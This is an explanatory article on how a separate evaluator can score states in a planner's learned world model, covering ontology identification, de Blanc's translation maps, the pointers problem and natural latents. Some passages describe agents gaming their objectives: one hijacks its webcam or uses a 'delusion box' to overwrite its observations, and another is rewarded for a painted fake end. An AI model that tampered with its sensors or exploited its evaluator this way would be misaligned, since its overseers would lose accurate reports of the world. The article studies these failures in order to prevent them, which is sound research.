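# How a separate evaluator can judge states in a planner's learned world model

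## What are the planner, the evaluator and the ontology?

Some artificial agents choose what to do by predicting the results of many possible actions and picking the actions whose results score best. A world model makes the predictions. It is usually a neural network that engineers train on recordings of actions and their results. The planner searches through the possible actions, and the evaluator assigns the scores. The evaluator may be a learned function, a fixed formula or a person. Engineers can build the world model and the evaluator separately, from different data, so each may describe the same situation in its own terms. An ontology is the set of states, objects and distinctions that a system uses to describe the world. If the planner and the evaluator use different ontologies, a plan can get the wrong score even when the prediction is right and the goal is sound.

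### The parts of a planning agent

Suppose a kitchen robot has to push a cup along a counter towards a sink at the right-hand end. Its camera produces an image, the observation o. An encoder e turns the image into a list of numbers, z = e(o), called the latent state, which is the robot's internal description of the scene. A predictor f takes a latent state and an action a, such as a short push, and predicts the next latent state, z′ = f(z, a). In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained only these two parts, using camera images and recorded actions with no rewards. Their encoder reduces each image to 192 numbers. The encoder in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) produces far more, splitting an image into 256 patches and outputting 1,280 numbers for each. In both systems, training determines what each number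 represents, rather than an engineer.

An encoded state is computed from a real image. An imagined state, written ẑ, is the predictor's output, and there is no image of the situation it describes. *CARE-WM* (2026) explains that training normally gives the predictor encoded states as input, while planning starts from encoded states and then feeds the predictor its own outputs. After a few steps, every input is imagined. An evaluator that scores encoded states well may score imagined states less well.

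Suppose the robot looks three pushes ahead. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, score a candidate sequence of actions by adding up the predicted rewards along the way and a final estimate of everything that comes later, and Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, start from the same sum. For three steps it reads:

R(ẑ₀, a₀) + γR(ẑ₁, a₁) + γ²R(ẑ₂, a₂) + γ³V(ẑ₃)

Here ẑ₀ is the encoding of the current observation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner samples many action sequences, shifts its sampling towards those with the highest sums, and repeats. The robot then carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

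R and V are different kinds of evaluator. The reward model R scores a state or step in itself. The critic V, or value function, estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, given how it will behave. A state in which a cup is close to the sink but wedged behind a kettle might get a high R and a low V. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a similar agent design, in which a hard-wired cost computes the agent's immediate discomfort and a trainable critic predicts future values of that cost.

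LeWorldModel has neither a reward model nor a critic. Its user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a goal state, and the planner minimises the squared distance between the last imagined state and that goal state. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) observes that this latent distance alone determines how the candidates rank.

A human judge is also an evaluator, with an unwritten ontology. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses different sets of features for the human and the AI, links the two sets with an "ontology translation", and allows that the human may fail to recognise a feature present in what they observe.

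### One goal in two ontologies

The sum above can be computed only if R and V accept the planner's latent states as input. They often do, because the same engineers trained all the parts together. A problem arises when the goal was defined first, in different terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an early version of this problem. Programmers give an agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in an ontology they understand, and the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one. The old function assigns no number to the new states, so the agent must translate the function before it can evaluate them. With a separately built evaluator, the same mismatch can exist from the start, even if the planner's ontology never changes.

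The evaluator describes the world using a set of states X, and the goal R assigns a number to each state in X. The planner's latent states belong to a different set, Z. Scoring a latent state z therefore requires a translation map τ from Z to X, and the score is R(τ(z)).

The cup example shows what happens without τ. The evaluator describes the cup's position as (x, y), where x is the number of units to the right of the counter's centre and y is the number of units from the centre line towards the wall. The sink is on the right, so the goal is R(x, y) = x. The planner's encoder stores the same position as (−y, x), which is rotated a quarter turn. If the evaluator reads the first stored number as x, as it would in its own ontology, it gets −y instead.

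| Cup position (x, y) | Score it deserves | Planner's code (−y, x) | Score from the first stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 |
| (1, −4) | 1 | (4, 1) | 4 |

The ranking is reversed, so a planner that searches for high scores would push the cup towards the front edge of the counter and over it, with the score rising all the way.

The world model's predictions would not reveal the fault. A push of two units to the right adds (2, 0) to the position and (0, 2) to the code, and the predictor can learn to add (0, 2) as easily as (2, 0). Rotating the code doesn't change any distances, so the prediction error stays exactly the same. LeWorldModel's training objective has two terms, the squared prediction error and a penalty that pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Neither term favours one orientation of the code over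 another.

Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove a more general result in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Suppose a world model with encoder e and predictor f predicts perfectly. Any invertible matrix A gives a linear recoding of its states that loses no information. The new encoder outputs A·e(o), and the new predictor undoes the recoding, applies the old predictor and recodes the result, giving A·f(A⁻¹z, a). This new model also predicts perfectly over any number of steps. Yet one such recoding can place the first of two goals closer to the present state while another places the second closer, by an arbitrarily large factor, provided the two goals do not lie on one line through that state.

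This matters for agents that score by distance. A quarter turn of the coordinates doesn't affect their scores if the same encoder handles the goal picture, because turning preserves distances. Stretching the coordinates can change which of two spots is closer. For example, (3, 1) is about 3.2 units from a cup at (0, 0), and (1, −4) is about 4.1 units away. If every first coordinate is multiplied by ten, the distances become roughly 30 and 10.8, so the second spot is now closer. The theorem doesn't establish whether a trained encoder will distort distances like this, but it does establish that good prediction is no evidence that it won't.

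Independently trained networks end up with codes that other networks cannot use. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split agents that drive in a simulated car race into an encoder and a controller, which picks actions from the latent state. They then connected one agent's encoder to another's controller. Even when both agents had trained on the same task with the same green background and differed only in random seed, the combination scored 175 on average. Translating between the two with a linear map plus a shift raised the score to 822. The experiment tested a controller rather than an evaluator, but the controller also had to read latent states from an encoder it had not trained with.

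The remedy has limits. Ricciardi and colleagues had to estimate the map from pairs of observations that show the same situation to both encoders. In a second game, landing a spacecraft, the map raised the score in one setting from −413 to 19, but agents trained end to end scored 221. The researchers suspect that even small translation errors greatly reduce the score in this game.

### What a new readout can repair

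The repair is easy in the cup case. The correct map is τ(z₁, z₂) = (z₂, −z₁), and the correct score is the second stored number, z₂. The evaluator can learn this score from examples. Suppose it computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ with unknown weights, and we give it the correct scores for the two states in the table. The weights must then satisfy −w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 and 4w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the only solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Two labelled examples are enough here because the code is tiny and the relation is linear, but real codes need many more.

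A probe is a small model trained to read one property from another system's latent states. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, fitted one to a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a simple simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. The probe learned from 350 positions and explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position across 150 new ones. The planner minimised the squared distance between latent states, which had a correlation of only 0.43 with true distance and fell as true distance grew beyond about 120 units. The latent states therefore encoded position, but the planner's score made poor use of it. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the latent states, but not whether the evaluator reads it.

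The code must keep whatever the goal depends on, because no readout can restore a distinction that the code has dropped. Suppose the encoder stored only −y. Cups at (3, 1) and (1, 1) would both be encoded as −1, so any function of the code would give them the same score, though the first should score 3 and the second 1. An encoder that stored only x would work for this goal but fail for the next one.

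Low prediction error does not protect against this either. An encoder that maps every image to the same numbers makes prediction trivial, and the second term in LeWorldModel's training objective is there to prevent this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a version without this term, prediction error was four orders of magnitude lower, but success fell on every task.

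### Three interfaces between planner and evaluator

One way to connect the two parts is to translate the goal. The evaluator keeps its own states X, and a translation map τ takes each latent state to one of them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a version in which designers specify the objects they care about, and the utility function applies to whatever in the learned model matches those specifications. Singh's probe can also act as the translation map. When Singh changed only how plans were scored, using the distance between decoded positions, the agent reached 44 of 50 goals a hundred steps away, up from 13. The advantage of this approach is that a person can still read the goal, but it depends on τ being right for imagined states as well as encoded ones.

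Alternatively, the evaluator can judge decoded outputs. A decoder turns the imagined state into something observable, such as a picture of the counter, and the evaluator scores the picture. The planner and evaluator then don't need a common code, because both work with images, and the evaluator can be a person. Many current world models have no decoder. Hansen and colleagues deliberately left one out of TD-MPC2, arguing that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to better control. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* raises an older objection. It considers defining goals purely on what the agent perceives, because the format of perception stays fixed when the ontology changes. But it points out that builders care about changes in the environment, and any signal the agent processes is only a proxy for those changes. For example, a picture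 of a clean counter may not show that the cup is broken on the floor.

The remaining option is to train the evaluator directly on latent states paired with their rewards. R and V in TD-MPC2 work this way, with no explicit τ, because the evaluator learns the translation and the goal together. The evaluator then depends on one particular code. Evers and colleagues describe such reward and value networks as coupled to the predictor. Sommer and Schilling, whose planner takes its signals from such a critic, have to retrain the critic for every new world model. The evaluator is also harder to inspect, because there is no intermediate description in which a person could look for the mistake when a score is wrong.

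### Mismatch, prediction error and a badly chosen goal

Sometimes a plan scores well and turns out badly because the predictor is wrong, even though the ontologies don't clash. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Sommer and Schilling found that LeWorldModel predicted successful grasps, with the cube attached to the arm, when the gripper had in fact missed. A flawless τ would translate this false state faithfully, and the evaluator would correctly give it a high score. The fix is a better predictor. Retraining the world model on the agent's own failures, and then the planner on the corrected model, raised success from 92.7% to 95.0%.

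Min and colleagues devised a test to separate prediction errors from scoring errors. From one starting state, they ran 300 action sequences in a simulator and scored each twice, once from the imagined outcome and once from the encoded real outcome. They then compared both rankings with the physical error, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For a two-jointed arm, LeWorldModel's correlation rose from 0.46 with imagined outcomes to 0.98 with real ones, so nearly all of the loss came from prediction. For a block-pushing task it rose from 0.19 to 0.63, which leaves much of the loss unexplained by prediction. In the cube task both correlations stayed near zero, so the score failed even on real outcomes. The test doesn't show whether the code had lost the cube's position or the distance formula was measuring it badly. A probe can help answer that, as Singh's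 did for the two rooms.

The goal itself may also be wrong. If the owner wants the cup in the sink, a score for rightward position is only an approximation, and it will reward pushing the cup past the sink however accurately the state is translated. Singh's experiment contains a mild case of this. The distance between decoded positions was an accurate reading of the code, but it ignored the wall between the rooms, so a spot just behind the wall counted as near. A learned estimate of the number of steps between two states predicted spatial distance less accurately, but it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. The agent reached 49 of the 50 distant goals with this estimate and 44 with decoded distance. The difference is small and comes from one environment and one trained model, but it is in the direction one would expect if the more accurate translation was paired with a slightly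 worse goal.

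## How can a goal be carried from one ontology to another?

The translation map for the cup on the counter was easy to write because a person knew both codes. When an agent learns its own world model, nobody may know how the new code works, or whether it represents the thing the goal is about. Finding that thing in the new code is called the ontology identification problem. The case in the previous section, where an agent replaces the ontology its goal refers to, is called an ontological crisis.

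### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. The page describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine has unlimited computing power, so the task's difficulty cannot come from a lack of computation.

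Two gaps in our knowledge remain. One is the unknown substrate, meaning that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. We can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but physicists may yet find something underneath quarks. The other is the unknown representation, meaning that we may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

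AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, shows the representation gap. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its sensory inputs and rewards, and it relies most on the programs that have predicted well. We can interpret a program's outputs because they are predictions of what the agent's webcam will send. The program may also contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its internal states.

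Arbital isolates the substrate gap by restricting AIXI to universes built from classical atoms, as a physicist might have described them in 1900. Every carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of its bonded neighbours. The goal counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects, so the agent can easily find diamonds in its model. Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that imaginary computer. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist in our universe.

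Intuitively, the agent should decide that carbon was six-proton nuclei all along and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also require new decisions, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle the question.

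A commenter on the page objects that the problem is an artefact of the example, because nobody would build a real system by writing down a model of the world and pointing at the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed, but accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem. The objection is a good reason to doubt hand-written goals, but it doesn't remove the representation gap. Arbital expects that gap to appear long before an agent discovers new physics, since the agent only has to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

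### A map built from structure

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* proposes a translation procedure for a small class of ontologies called finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading.

Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which the column for each present state lists the probabilities of the next states. A single output matrix A has a column for each state that lists the probabilities of the sensor readings. The old ontology O₀ has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new ontology O₁ has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both ontologies have the same actions and possible sensor readings.

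The programmer has defined a utility function U on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, which serves the same purpose as the translation map τ in the cup example. The map is stochastic, meaning it can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The utility function on new states is then U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of U over the old states φ can send it to, weighted by probability.

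De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ despite the notation. He chooses the two maps together so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible.

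The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), which shows how badly the distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is zero when they agree. When P is certain of one outcome, it reduces to −log of the probability that Q gives to that outcome, so it is infinite if Q rules the outcome out. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps should minimise the sum of four parts:

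- **Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ)**: translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of the action there, and translate back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction.
- **D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)**: translate a new state into the old model and predict the sensor reading there. It should match the reading that the new model predicts.
- **Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)**: predict the old model's transitions by going through the new model.
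- **D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)**: predict the old model's sensor readings by going through the new model.

The published formula has an extra map in front of each product in the two sensor parts, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.

### The corridor that grows by one place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The right end has utility 1 and every other place has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

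De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that lower the total. Different random starting points led to different local optima. The best result of ten runs gave this φ, where each column shows how one new place is spread over the old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
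| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility U∘φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end maps to the matching old end, and the new middle place is split almost equally between the old second and third places. Since U is 1 only at the old right end, the utility of each new place is its number in the "Old 4" row. The new right end keeps utility 1, and the other places get 0.

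The sensor readings determine this result. The sensor always reads "right end" at the new fifth place, and the only old place with that reading is the fourth. The sensor cost for the new fifth place is therefore −log of the weight that φ puts on the old fourth place, which is zero only if that weight is 1. De Blanc mentions another answer that someone might find natural, though it is less plausible, which is that the agent should stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. Mapping the new fourth place to the old right end would produce that answer, but the sensor cost would be infinite, because the sensor reads "neither" at the new fourth place and never does at the old right end.

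The fit is worse in the middle. Suppose the agent steps right from the new third place, which certainly takes it to the fourth. The prediction through the old model starts at the old second place with probability 0.503 and steps to the old third place, which φ⁻¹ sends to the new fourth place with probability 0.715. The correct result therefore gets a probability of 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36. Translating the new third place into the old model and back returns it to itself with probability 0.276. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to lossless, which is true of the ends but overstated for the middle. The loss does no harm here because every place in the middle has the same utility.

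### A faked right end

The corridor is an easy case because only one new state produces the reading that the goal depends on. The case below is an original derivation from de Blanc's criterion, not a result he published.

Suppose the new model has a sixth state, an alcove beside the fourth place where someone has painted a copy of the end wall. When the agent steps right from the fourth place, it reaches the real end or the alcove with equal probability. From either one, a step left returns it to the fourth place and a step right changes nothing. The sensor reads "right end" in both, but in the alcove the reading is false.

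The sensor cost for the alcove is again −log of the weight that φ puts on the old right end, so it is zero only if φ sends the alcove there completely. If φ⁻¹ splits the old right end equally between the real end and the alcove, and the rest of the published maps stay the same, then every transition term that involves the alcove's column of φ is also lowest when that column puts all its weight on the old right end. The six states then have utilities 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the real end to the alcove.

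A better search wouldn't help, because swapping the names of the real end and the alcove leaves every matrix the same. De Blanc requires φ to ignore names, so any method that meets this requirement has no basis for favouring the real end. Adding a "painted end" state to the old ontology wouldn't help either if it had the same transitions and readings, because a map that confused the two ends would score as well as the correct one. The models must include some difference that bears on the goal, such as a second sensor that can distinguish paint from a wall.

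Differences in behaviour alone would not bring the fake's utility down to zero. If the alcove led somewhere else, the transition terms might shift some of its weight to other old states, but giving the old right end zero weight would still make the sensor term infinite. The same formula also produces the opposite error, since a real right end with a broken sensor that always reads "neither" can't get the full utility of 1. A vault camera that still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it poses the same difficulty.

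De Blanc doesn't discuss faked readings, but he acknowledges other limits. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies. It doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors have been replaced. He also questions treating uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about which state the world is in. One could instead give the agent a single large model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest, though he leaves open how it should do so.

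### Goals on percepts and goals on the learned model

A goal defined on percepts, the agent's sensory inputs, does not need to be translated when the agent's ontology changes, but it is only about a proxy for the world. AIXI has such a goal, because reward is one of its inputs. An agent can control the proxy without changing anything else. Arbital points out that an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

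Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses a formal version by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who give the agent access to a "delusion box" that can overwrite its observations. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists and works. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box supplies the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent can earn 0.8 on average without it. In Ring and Orseau's bound, leaving the box alone is then worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). Using the box is worth more once p is above about 0.83, and the agent can raise p by exploring. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

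His alternative has two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of hidden states, and the sum weights the utility of each history by its probability. The agent gets the function u_q by matching the programmers' specification to something in q.

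In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables, and the agent's two sensors show two of them. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". It can also overwrite both sensors. The readings normally repeat every seven steps, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so the agent needs a third variable to explain them. If the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if it had never been interrupted, so the state of the cycle must be stored outside the sensors. About one step in a hundred breaks the cycle at random. The agent therefore leaves its sensors alone, because it would guess worse and earn less if it overwrote them.

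A second example uses a variable that the agent does observe and has to predict one step ahead. The variable can change only every fourth step, and then at random. An agent that watches the variable is right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its sensor averages 0.5.

These examples support the claim that model-based agents can avoid deceiving themselves under certain conditions. The agent keeps watching because watching improves its estimates, but Hibbard concedes that it loses this incentive once it has learned a deterministic environment. The specification must also match exactly one thing, so "the variable that is not observed" fails if there are two such variables or none. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and that designers of real agents will know enough about the world to write good specifications.

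For the painted wall, the result depends on the specification. Hibbard's agent can separate the sensor from the world because it causes the false readings itself and can compare what happens with and without them. If the specification for the corridor were only "the place where the sensor reads right end", the alcove would also match it.

Arbital lists similar ways to attach a goal to a learned model. An agent could search the model for something with the structure of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and could ask the programmers about ambiguous cases. Both searches need a model in which parts and causes are visible, which AIXI's arbitrary programs don't provide. To ask the programmers, the agent has to find them in its new ontology, which may raise the original problem again.

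### When the goal refers to nothing

So far the old ontology has belonged to an earlier version of the agent or to its programmers. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers the case where it belongs to the human mind. A latent variable is something in a model that is inferred rather than observed directly, such as the position of an atom in a tree or the happiness of a stranger. Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly functions of such variables. For example, we want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in our own models, and to say what "correspond" means.

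The variables that a person cares about may not correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, but no state of the world makes a ghost happy. If an AI tries to help by planning with the person's model, its predictions will contain the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person cares about may not be defined in it.

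Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the dilemma. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide, but few of its pictures show it. The person ranks that world highly, and the AI concludes that people prefer atrocities that go unreported. The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but the person can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may involve things the person has no concept of. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because those choices depend on what people believe about the latent variables, and the AI can't learn from them how much someone values a stranger whom none of their choices will affect.

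Wentworth thinks there is hope for some cases. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and we can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern. Research on natural latents tries to state when two models must share a variable in this way.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, doubts that the most faithful translation is the right target. Suppose people treat depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI models a set of symptoms that reinforce one another and has no variable for depression. Demski proposes that people should have good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track what they care about, just as a patient may trust a psychiatrist's assessment above their own. The AI shouldn't settle for convincing people that they have been cured, and it shouldn't give up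 its more detailed model. If no good translation exists, the AI should recognise this rather than use the least bad one.

De Blanc's map gives every new state counterparts among the old ones, however poor the match, because each column of φ must add up to 1. A high remaining cost could serve as a warning, but de Blanc sets no threshold for rejecting a map. The painted end would also be a poor test of such a warning, since its sensor cost is zero.

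Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which people justify honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop both, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. If they trust their own likely reaction, an AI can try to predict it and act on it. If they don't, they need time and help to think, and a formula that matches one model to another can't determine the choice.

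### Several problems under one name

These cases differ so much that it may be a mistake to look for a single solution. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) divides the problem by the kind of change in the model. One large group concerns granularity, where the new model describes the same environment in more or less detail.

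The easiest granularity cases have bridge laws, which tie a term in one theory to a term in the other. For example, a bridge law ties heat to molecular motion, so a goal about temperature can survive the change of theory. Multiple realisability is harder, because many different arrangements at the detailed level count as the same thing at the coarse level. Two people in pain may have brains in different physical states, and an agent that wants to relieve pain should recognise both states as pain. Incommensurable theories are the hardest. Newton and Einstein both explain the motion of the planets, but they use "mass" differently, and Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, argues that neither more data nor a bridge law connects the two uses.

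In the other group, the level of detail stays the same and the context changes. An agent that drives people to work to help a city's economy might learn astronomy and conclude that one journey makes no measurable difference to the universe. It should ignore the wider context. But a language program that has only processed letters and then discovers punctuation should take the wider context into account. Pärnpuu suggests running simulations to see whether the new context makes the original goal more or less achievable. Social concepts such as "person" need a different approach, because their content depends on how people speak and behave and has changed over time.

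The thesis contains no experiments, and Pärnpuu accepts that most real cases mix several types and that a unified theory may come later. But the classification helps explain what went wrong in the alcove. Two brains in pain are two detailed states that should map to one coarse state. The real end and the painted end also map to one coarse state, but they shouldn't. Both maps merge two states into one, so whether the merger is acceptable depends on what the goal was for, which transitions and sensor readings don't show.

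## When is a translation between two ontologies guaranteed?

De Blanc's procedure always returns a map, even if nothing in the new ontology matches the old one well, so an evaluator needs more than the map. It would help to know, before anyone looks inside the planner, that its model contains the thing the goal refers to and that some function can read it out. Good predictions don't guarantee this, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous as indeterminacy. The rotated cup code was a mild case, because both codes held the same information. In a worse case, two models make identical predictions, but only one has a variable for the thing we value.

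In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell give conditions that rule out the worse case.

### Alice, Bob and two observables

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be pictures from two cameras. Each model also has a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, which may be a single number or a long list of them. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

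- **Agreement on observables**: both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation**: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The latent accounts for everything the observables have in common. For example, the bias of a bent coin mediates between two batches of flips, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other.

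The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy means that each observable determines the latent by itself: Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, since any one patch reveals it.

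Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that also track approximation errors. When the conditions hold exactly and the latents are discrete, a few lines are enough to prove it. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), and Bob's mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given his latent. For any value b of Bob's latent and any value c of Alice's, let p be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) = c. Since f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁), the probability that both equal c is also p. Independence makes that probability p × p. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1, and Bob's latent determines Alice's.

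For the other direction, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because it has no variation left to share with X₂ once we know it. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, she must be able to determine hers from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so she must be able to determine her latent from X₂ alone too, which is the redundancy condition.

If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they encode the same information differently. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given it.

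### The evaluator as Alice, the planner as Bob

Let Λᴬ be the evaluator's concept and Λᴮ the planner's latent state. If Λᴬ is a natural latent, some function τ computes it from Λᴮ. This function is the translation map, and it exists even if nobody knows how the planner's code works.

The proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's requires Alice's latent to be redundant but not to mediate, which helps in practice. Suppose two cameras both show where a cup is. Their pictures also share the lighting in the room, so the cup's position doesn't mediate between them. But each picture still reveals the position, so any latent state that explains everything the pictures share must also determine the position, even if it encodes the position in a rotated or stretched form.

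The planner's world model must also give the observables the same probabilities as the evaluator's model, and its latent state must account for everything the observables share. A trained network will meet these conditions only roughly, and it may meet neither if its training data were very different from the evaluator's. The theorem also gives no method for finding τ, which could be too complicated to learn from the available examples. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

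Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed molecular states of separate chunks of the gas. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, chunks that are far enough apart should be nearly independent given the temperature, so temperature also nearly mediates between them. Suppose an evaluator's target is 20 degrees, but the planner's model represents molecules and has no temperature variable. If the planner's latent state explains why distant chunks agree, then temperature can be computed as a function of that state. The bridge law between heat and molecular motion is such a function. They offer the example as intuition, without a calculation.

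They calculate the error for a coin whose bias Carol doesn't know, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is equivalent to the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is only nearly redundant, because it occasionally differs between batches. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and the prior probability that the bias is within 0.03 of one half is 0.06. In that range the majority is close to a toss-up, which contributes about 0.06 bits.

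In general, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If Bob tracks only the bias, he can therefore nearly always recover which side came up more often. But knowing only that heads came up more often leaves a wide range of possible biases.

This bound is an average over the coins Carol expects to meet. For a perfectly fair coin, the uncertainty is about one bit, and no translation can remove it. A planner chooses which situations to bring about, so if its search favours the equivalent of nearly fair coins, the average error could be far above 0.12 bits.

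### A fact that only one camera shows

Redundancy is a demanding condition, and some things we value won't meet it. The example below is hypothetical and doesn't come from Wentworth and Lorell.

A cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the counter, and one cup in ten has a crack in its side. An overhead camera shows only the cup's position, while a side camera also shows whether it is cracked. The evaluator's latent is the pair (position, crack), and its goal scores a whole cup 1 and a cracked cup 0. The planner's latent is only the position.

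Both latents mediate, because the position completely determines the overhead picture, which makes the two pictures independent given the position. The two models also agree on the probability of every pair of pictures. But the planner's model treats the crack as a dark line that appears at random in one side picture out of ten, so its latent state is the same for a cracked cup as for a whole one. Any τ must therefore give both cups the same score, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the crack remain. The guarantee fails because the overhead picture doesn't reveal the crack.

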